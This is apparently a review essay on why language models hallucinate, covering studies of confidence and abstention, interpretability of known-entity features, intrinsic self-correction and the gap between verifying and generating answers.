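Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma was slightly less accurate on the questions it answered when steered towards high confidence (53.7%) than when steered towards low confidence (59.2%).

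A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of this effect to steering moving probability from abstaining to the real options. It attributed another 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning that steering made Gemma more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

The 67.1% is less informative than it looks. Gemma abstains when the fifth option has the highest probability, and the analysis measured the shift in probability as the change in the gap between the most probable real option and the fifth. That gap almost determines whether Gemma abstains, so changes in it would account for much of the effect of any vector that made Gemma abstain less often, even one unrelated to confidence.

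The steering vector has a similar problem. In the high-margin group, the average probability was 64% for the best answer and 12% for abstaining. In the low-margin group, the figures were 29% and 27%. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. The prediction from the first phase avoids this problem because that phase had no fifth option, but it can't establish causation. Together, the two results make it likely that confidence affects abstention, though the steering experiment doesn't prove this as directly as the paper's title suggests.

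### Following a stated threshold

The fourth phase tests roughly what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls behavioural calibration. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased by about 1.1 percentage points per step.

It didn't follow the instruction exactly. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

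T = 1.80 C − 97.6

where C is now a percentage. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have T = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's value was about 46%, so it abstained half the time even when its confidence was well above the threshold. The multiplier on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Results from a prompt chosen this way show that Gemma can follow such an instruction, but not that it usually will. Whether an open rubric works may depend on its wording.

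### Why stated confidence predicts abstention

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated probability did. Yet in all four models, it helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for calibrated probability, the question's difficulty and the other alternatives. Calibrated probability also improved predictions that already used stated confidence. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

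A measure that is less accurate at predicting which questions a model will get wrong can still predict which ones it will decline. Similarly, a student who thinks she is bad at chemistry may skip chemistry questions that she could have answered, so her opinion of herself predicts what she skips better than it predicts her mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues favour the explanation that both measures are incomplete readings of one richer signal inside the model. They trained linear probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered in the first phase. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in calibrated probability and 39% in stated confidence. Once a probe had the hidden state, adding either measure did little to improve its prediction of the other.

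This richer signal was no better at identifying correct answers. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the calibrated probability. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.81 for Gemma's calibrated probability, so the exact level is uncertain. Any further information about correctness in the hidden state did not help predict abstention. Gemma seems to abstain because its confidence is low, and its confidence is only moderately related to whether it is right.

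### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on model internals suggests one source of this confidence. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) studied Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the prompt named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it couldn't.

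When the researchers strengthened an unknown-entity feature in the chat model, the model tended to refuse questions about well-known subjects. When they strengthened a known-entity feature, the model tended to invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found these features using autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training apparently connected refusal to a distinction the base model had already learned.

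*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. If the question is about a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress these default features, and the model answers. When the researchers used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When they artificially activated the known-entity features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

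The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Their explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. The signal therefore tracks whether the name is familiar, but the decision to answer should depend on whether the model can recall the requested fact.

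This helps explain why Cheang and colleagues found more associated hallucinations about popular subjects, and why training a model to refuse worked much better on unassociated ones. A default refusal would protect against inventing a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, but Barack Obama's name would switch that refusal off.

### Uncertainty that doesn't reach the output

A model could also detect that it is uncertain and answer anyway. The paper that became *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) argued for this when it appeared in March 2026 as *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*. It compared factual questions with questions that tend to produce hallucinations and questions that are impossible to answer. In three language models, the hidden states for the uncertain questions were spread over more dimensions. (The text says two to three times as many, but its figures for these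 models show at most 1.6 times.)

The hidden states for factual and uncertain questions also differed along a consistent direction. But shifting them slightly along that direction changed the output no more than shifting them slightly in a random direction. The paper concluded that hallucination is a failure to use uncertainty that the model has already detected.

In one experiment, the researchers connected a probe to the output so that the model refused whenever the probe detected an uncertain question. Refusals on uncertain questions rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B. This confirms that the hidden states distinguish the types of question. But a rule that refused everything would also score 100%, so the result is useful only if the probe rarely triggers on questions the model can answer. Impossible questions are also probably easier to recognise than ordinary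 questions that the model can't answer.

These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that confidence affects abstention. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit way to decline, and a signal might have a large effect when declining is an option but little effect on ordinary answers. The models also differed in size, with 3 billion parameters in the probe experiment and at least 27 billion in the abstention experiment.

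In the later version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson make a narrower claim and report that they had processed the final hidden state incorrectly in an earlier version, which distorted several results. They ask whether the right answer is detectable inside a model that gives a wrong one. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each. When a model did not rank the right answer's first token highest, they compared that token with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. They used three methods to read the model's middle layers and counted the right answer as readable if it scored above every decoy.

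The right answer was readable in 30% to 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures, depending on the method, but all three methods agreed in only 13%. Guessing would rank the right answer above all eight decoys about 11% of the time. So the model has partly retrieved the right answer in some failures, but there is little evidence that it has in most of them.

Ruscio and Thompson then raised the strength of the right answer in the final hidden state to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the right first token the top-ranked one for the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Failures where the right answer had been readable were no easier to repair than the others. The repair also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so a model could not use it to correct itself.

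### Wrong with high confidence

A threshold on confidence can only catch errors that the model makes with low confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi and colleagues looked for errors made with high confidence. They found questions that a model could consistently answer correctly, then made small changes to the prompt and collected the cases where it answered wrongly. Some of these wrong answers had high certainty, as measured by both token probability and semantic entropy.

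The model gives the right answer when the prompt is slightly different, so these errors don't come from a lack of knowledge. High certainty on one prompt therefore doesn't mean that the model would give the same answer on another. Asking the question in several different ways might reveal such an error, but repeating it ten times in the same words would miss it.

In the previous experiments, LLaMA gave associated errors about as much probability as its correct answers, so a threshold strict enough to exclude "Chicago" would also exclude many correct answers. Post-training can make a model more cautious, but caution alone won't make its confidence more accurate.

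### Are hallucinations shameless guesses?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that models say false things for the same reason that students guess in exams. A student who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith" and have perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which is better than leaving a blank. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, and would certainly not write a whole essay of invented history with an invented source. Alexander argues that models lack this embarrassment and that their training rewards guessing. He thinks a model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong.

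The comparison fits unassociated hallucinations well, because the model's probabilities show that it is guessing. It is also consistent with GPT-4o declining to answer more than half the questions when allowed to, mostly those on which its confidence was lower. It also fits the argument that tests that don't penalize wrong answers reward guessing.

Pretraining penalises a model for any probability it puts on the wrong token, since this leaves less for the right one, so Alexander is wrong to write that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. The best policy for the Arizona question is to give "John Smith" a probability of 0.01%, not to commit to him. The commitment comes later, when the program draws one answer from the distribution and the text continues as if that answer were true. Post-training determines whether the model adds a warning or declines to answer.

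The comparison fails for confident errors. A student who writes "John Smith" knows the guess is probably wrong, but LLaMA's probabilities did not indicate this for associated errors. A closer human parallel is someone who firmly remembers that Obama was born in Chicago. Alexander's account also implies that a model could stop hallucinating by becoming more willing to admit ignorance, but that would not prevent these errors.

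Alexander also writes that when researchers observe a model hallucinating, features related to deception are active, so the model fails a kind of lie detector test. None of the experiments described so far shows this. The features in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to whether a name was familiar, and Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements largely failed to detect lies.

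Even if a feature labelled "deception" were active during hallucinations, it might be responding to fiction, role play or any invented detail rather than to deception. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet establish how reliable deception detectors are, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Alexander gave up the word "lies", which was in his original title, because the model has no better answer to hide. His case is stronger without the deception features, since a model can have low confidence in an answer without intending to mislead anyone.

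### How often models answer when they should decline

A model should ideally decline a question that it can't answer correctly. The table shows how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of all the questions they didn't get right. It covers two models in the abstention experiment and the two models whose SimpleQA results OpenAI published.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
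|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, four options and a prompt urging caution | 30% | 13% | 57% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B, same test | 42% | 31% | 27% | 53% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

The range from 19% to 99% is too wide to give a single figure for how often language models guess. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because in one the models were given options and urged to be cautious, while in the other they answered freely. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these are not the rates of the strongest models in 2026.

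A low rate alone also doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. GPT-4o has the lowest rate in the table partly because it declined hundreds of questions that it could have answered correctly. Based on the totals from the first two phases, abstaining would improve GPT-4o's score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

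## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes without outside help?

A model that declines a question avoids a wrong answer but doesn't supply a right one. Step 4 of the argument is that a model cannot correct itself. Researchers test this by asking a model to revise its answer without tools, labels or outside feedback, a process they call intrinsic self-correction.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake and repairing it. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, 5 eggs break, and a model is asked how many are left. It writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 5 = 33. Detecting the error means judging that 33 is wrong, locating it means picking out the multiplication, and repairing it means reaching 31. The model can also reach 31 without detecting the error, by solving the problem again from the start.

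### The arithmetic of a second attempt

Revising can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. If a model starts with accuracy a, spoils a share f of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones when it revises. This lowers its accuracy by 4 percentage points. The other 20% of its answers were wrong to begin with, so it has to fix more than a fifth of those to improve overall. If it fixes only 15% of them, its accuracy falls to 79%. A model that starts at 95% and changes the same share of its right answers to wrong ones would have to fix more than 95% of its errors to improve.

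Suppose revision corrects a share c of a model's wrong answers and makes a share f of its correct answers wrong. Revision then raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below c/(c + f), which is 75% when c is 15% and f is 5%. If these rates stayed constant, repeated revision would bring accuracy close to 75% whether it started at 80% or at 40%. In practice, c would probably fall from one round to the next, because the errors that survive a revision tend to be harder to correct.

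Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied these rates in 29 open models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems at its first attempt. When it revised, it repaired 27 of its 99 errors and spoiled 31 right answers, so its total fell to 1,216. It repaired 27% of its errors and spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers, but it had too few errors for this to pay off. (A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off the model's reasoning in about half of its first attempts, so it might do better with more room.)

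On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to 72%. A starting accuracy of 17% is very low for this model on school maths, so the test format may have lowered its initial score.

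Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on the maths problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. These totals are provisional because Zhang could check only two of the 82 results against complete records.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising their yes/no answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. Instructions that urged a model to switch increased the number of right answers it spoiled by more than the number of wrong answers it fixed. In a test on maths problems, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model kept nearly all its answers, and its score was 533 both before and after.

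A model would do better if it revised only the answers that needed it. Zhang trained separate classifiers to choose these answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes/no questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier selected. However, training the classifier requires labelled examples, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

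### When the experimenter knows which answers are wrong

Some of the gains reported in early work on self-correction depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without this help. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate what self-correction could do.

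If a model revises only its wrong answers, f is zero, so even random guessing helps. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, and someone tells it to choose again whenever it is wrong. If it picks at random from the other three options, it corrects a third of its errors and scores 73%, even though it cannot identify which answers were wrong by itself.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models even more help. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model answered wrongly, they showed the model its reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with its own hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many were repetitive or included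 irrelevant statements.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with this much help would also fail without it. This doesn't quite follow, because their test depends on the model writing a useful hint, and the model tries again without access to its earlier solution. A model that writes poor hints might still find an arithmetic slip in a solution it has been given. But a second attempt with no hint would probably have fixed some errors too, so the hints may account for less than the full 4.4 points.

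### Answers that a model can check against the question

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where self-correction works without outside help. One task they used was SAT, in which a model gets a list of logical conditions, such as "A or not B", and has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. They also used BBEH, which contains difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions.

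Their published breakdown of repaired and spoiled answers gives these rates:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 0% | 74% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84% | 3.5% | 25% | 85% |
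| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 27% | 16% | 35% |

These results refute step 4 as a general claim. On SAT, all five models tested improved substantially or reached 100% without outside feedback. A SAT question contains everything needed to check an answer, so a model can find its error without consulting another source. On the expert questions, where a model must rely mostly on what it remembers, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

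The pattern also held within BBEH. Two other language models rated how easy it is to verify an answer to each type of puzzle, and the types rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains (rank correlation 0.65). Ratings by language models are only a rough guide. The revised answers also came after one or two extra passes through the problem, so some of the improvement might come from more reasoning rather than checking.

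A model can also revise its answers automatically. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that points to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Sometimes the instruction to revise tells the model what standard to meet. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote less toxic text after repeated general instructions to do so, and the improvement levelled off within about six rounds on average. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions, even after several rounds of moral ones, the model's hidden states shifted towards toxicity. This looks more like following an instruction about style than discovering a mistake.

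### Correcting a fact from memory

A trivia question usually contains nothing to check an answer against. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 such questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and requested a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

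Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed. In total it changed about half of its wrong answers, and about a third of those changes were correct, so it corrected roughly one error in six. The size of the overall gain implies that it replaced at most about 1% of its right answers with wrong ones. Self-correction therefore helped mainly because Gemma rarely changed a right answer.

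If Gemma had rejected every wrong answer and kept every right one, but still repaired only a third of its errors, it would have reached about 84%, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so randomly sampling a better answer on the second try can't explain the improvement. Kumaran and colleagues draw an analogy with human recall and recognition. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may come up with the wrong one and then realise it's wrong. Similarly, once a model has written its answer, it can process the question and the complete answer together, which it couldn't do while producing the answer.

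The researchers found evidence of this second evaluation in the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. Token probability predicted which of its own wrong answers Gemma would reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Gemma's stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe that read the hidden state at the line break reached about 0.9 or higher. When the researchers corrupted the answer in the prompt, Gemma largely lost its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer recovered about three quarters of that ability.

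The paper also claims that this signal shows whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error, but the evidence for this is weaker. A probe at the same position had an AUROC of only 0.61 when predicting which of Gemma's changes would succeed, though it reached 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Li suggests that self-correction may become less effective as models improve. He tested three older models on 500 multi-step school maths problems.

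| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Li's explanation is that weak models make many shallow errors, such as slips in arithmetic, while strong models make a few deep ones, such as misreading the problem. This is plausible, since a strong model will already have solved most of the problems where a second look would help. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, and three more repairs would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors as shallow or deep, which is a poor test of the explanation.

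Haiku repaired 43 errors but detected only 15, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's detection rate is hard to interpret because Li measured it only on wrong solutions, and a model that rejected every solution would score 100%. In Li's table, DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint about the error's location and five without, which contradicts his claim that these hints hurt all three models. The models wrote the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

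The newer results from Stav and colleagues don't settle the question. On the multiple-choice BBEH puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed 25% of its errors, while the four weaker models fixed between 11% and 27% of theirs. On the other BBEH puzzles, Gemini fixed only 9%, while the weaker models fixed between 14% and 24%.

Strong models have trouble gaining from revision, however deep their errors are, because they have far more right answers to spoil than errors to repair. If a model is right 97% of the time and can repair a quarter of its errors, revision raises its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 0.8% of its right answers.

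Evidence on models from mid-2026 is limited. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers. She then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, but in the basic version of the task it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. The study used only three exam answers and gave the models no chance to revise, so it did not test self-correction, but it does suggest that a convincing explanation of a mistake is poor evidence that a model could have caught it.

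### The self-correction blind spot

Models seem to find their own errors especially hard to detect. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. The comparison adjusts for how lenient each model is in general and how convincing each model's errors are.

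A model might accept its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it is less likely to question an answer in its own turn of the conversation, even when it has that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing a model the same error, identically worded, in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asked only the question, and Tsui inserted the wrong answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue.

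The test used three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with obvious mistakes, like the sum above.
- 1,313 school maths problems with an error that another language model had planted in the reasoning.
- 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made.

Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

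On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 still reached the right final answer in 99.7% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but in only 42.7% when the same error was in its own response, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's response and had the model continue from there. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. A reduction of that size would bring a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer when their own response contained an error, as a share of problems averaged over the three sets. The last column shows the related reasoning model, or the same model in its reasoning mode.

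| Model | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. They did not usually recheck what was already in their own responses.

The habit probably depends on the examples used in post-training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in post-training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median response contained none. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot on the three sets of errors shrank by 76%. More than 98% of these examples weren't about maths, so the training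 probably didn't teach the model much about the test problems.

In two smaller models, Tsui found a direction in the hidden states that separated errors in the user's turn from errors in the model's own turn. Shifting the hidden states towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own responses. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

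### How much is habit?

These results overstate how much "Wait" could help in ordinary use, because Tsui added it only where he knew there was an error. The same kind of help inflated the results of the early experiments. If a program added "Wait" to every answer, the model might also change some that were right, and the 89.3% reduction doesn't account for this.

The errors are also unusual. A language model would almost never write that 1 + 1 is 3, so the claim should be easy for it to reject once something prompts it to check. A model's own errors, however, were plausible enough for it to write. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

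These figures are a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to correct, since a different prompt might have revealed more. But they suggest that habit explains most failures on planted errors and perhaps only a few on natural ones. A model that associates Obama with Chicago more strongly than with Honolulu will probably accept "Chicago" from a user too.

### Training a model to check itself

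Training can make a model both more likely to correct itself and better at it. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its answers over several turns. Reasoning models can learn to do this within a single response. If training rewards a correct final answer, a solution that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as one that was right throughout. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response.

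However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that when reasoning models appear to check their work, the check usually has little effect on the final answer. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because a model might recover from an obvious planted error but confirm its own more plausible ones.

Chen and colleagues trained models specifically to judge their own solutions. They used three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a set of maths problems with known answers. Training repeated three steps:

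1. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a simple program labelled each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer.
2. The researchers dropped problems where all eight solutions were wrong, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest.
3. The model judged whether each chosen solution was correct, and earned a reward if its verdict matched the label.

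Equal numbers matter because a model that solves 90% of the problems could otherwise be right 90% of the time by approving everything. The learning algorithm compares several verdicts on the same solution. It gives each verdict a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight verdicts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six are wrong and get 0, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right verdicts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

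For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same models in the usual way, with a reward for solving the problems. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

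Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from learning to solve problems as from learning to judge solutions.

More surprisingly, learning to judge also made the models good at solving. Across six maths tests, the models trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest. Those trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens per problem when trained to judge as when trained to solve. The researchers think it did less unnecessary checking.

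A model that judges its own solutions with 70% accuracy can still reject more correct ones than wrong ones. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 problems and is equally accurate at judging right and wrong solutions. It will reject 14 of its 20 wrong solutions, but also 24 of its 80 right ones. Revising all 38 could easily do more harm than good.

As expected from step 5, the labels in this experiment came from outside the model. But the model needed them only during training, and afterwards it judged new solutions without them. So a model may need an outside standard to learn to check its work, but not every time it checks. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn the same skill from its own verdicts. If a model already accepts most of its errors, training on its own verdicts would often reward it for accepting them again.

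## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing it?

A model that judges answers better than it produces them could improve its answers without an outside source of truth. For example, it could write ten answers to a question, judge each one and keep only those it approves. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. Its size depends on the task, the model and, to a surprising extent, which wrong answers researchers ask the model to judge.

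### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models answer each question 128 times and then judge their own answers. In the simplest version, where the model either approves or rejects each answer, the gap for a question is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a share a of the answers is right, and the model approves a share h of the right ones and a share m of the wrong ones. Then

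gap = ah / (ah + (1 − a)m) − a

The gap is positive whenever h is greater than m, so even a poor judge can be useful. The model in the earlier example solves 80% of problems and judges its solutions with 70% accuracy. Revising every solution it rejects could do harm, but if it instead discards each one and tries again until it approves a solution, it will be right about 90% of the time (assuming all the problems are equally hard), a gap of 10 percentage points.

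A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than 1 point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 10 of a possible 20 points, or about half.

On school maths problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B mostly had no gap. When models reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, the relative gap increased with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not.

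All of these were base models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models, including post-trained ones, on nine tasks and found that the newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One possible reason is that these models already check while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. However, such phrases don't show that the checks work. Lu and colleagues also found that post-training made Qwen models approve more of their own wrong answers, which would also reduce the gap. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that a model already checks effectively while answering or that it is poor at checking.

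### Sudoku grids, names and prose

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps.

A computational gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but is quick to check, as with the SAT problems. Checking a Sudoku grid, for example, only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 Sudoku puzzles with 4-by-4 grids. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised the share correct to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. The rules for checking were the same for both models, so a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

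For factual questions, the gap between checking and answering is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. Checking a fact offers no shortcut like the one in Sudoku, since checking where Obama was born requires much the same knowledge as answering the question. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than 1 point on Natural Questions at every model size, although the largest model they list answered only 41% of the questions correctly. They concluded that models can't improve on such questions by checking themselves.

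But models sometimes recognise facts they can't recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the text leading up to them, but failed to recall 25–33% when answering questions without reasoning first. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four of the others.

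Reversed questions provide cleaner evidence. A model may be able to answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but not "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on such reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

A model would have an aesthetic gap if it could recognise good writing but not produce it. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. This kind of gap is the hardest to measure because there is no objective score for prose against which to compare the model's preferences.

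### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appears in a model's training data. To control this, Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts about subjects such as medicine and politics, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They had a language model write ten differently worded sentences for each fact, then trained eight models on the sentences, using a smaller version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

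The training sentences contained no questions. After each pass through them, the researchers asked the models to answer questions and to judge whether proposed answers were correct. They asked about each proposed answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model couldn't do well just by agreeing.

All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, they judged well above chance but named almost none of the answers. This gap between judging and producing usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers who watched only the loss would miss it.

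In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and then levelled off, with larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts retaining more of it.

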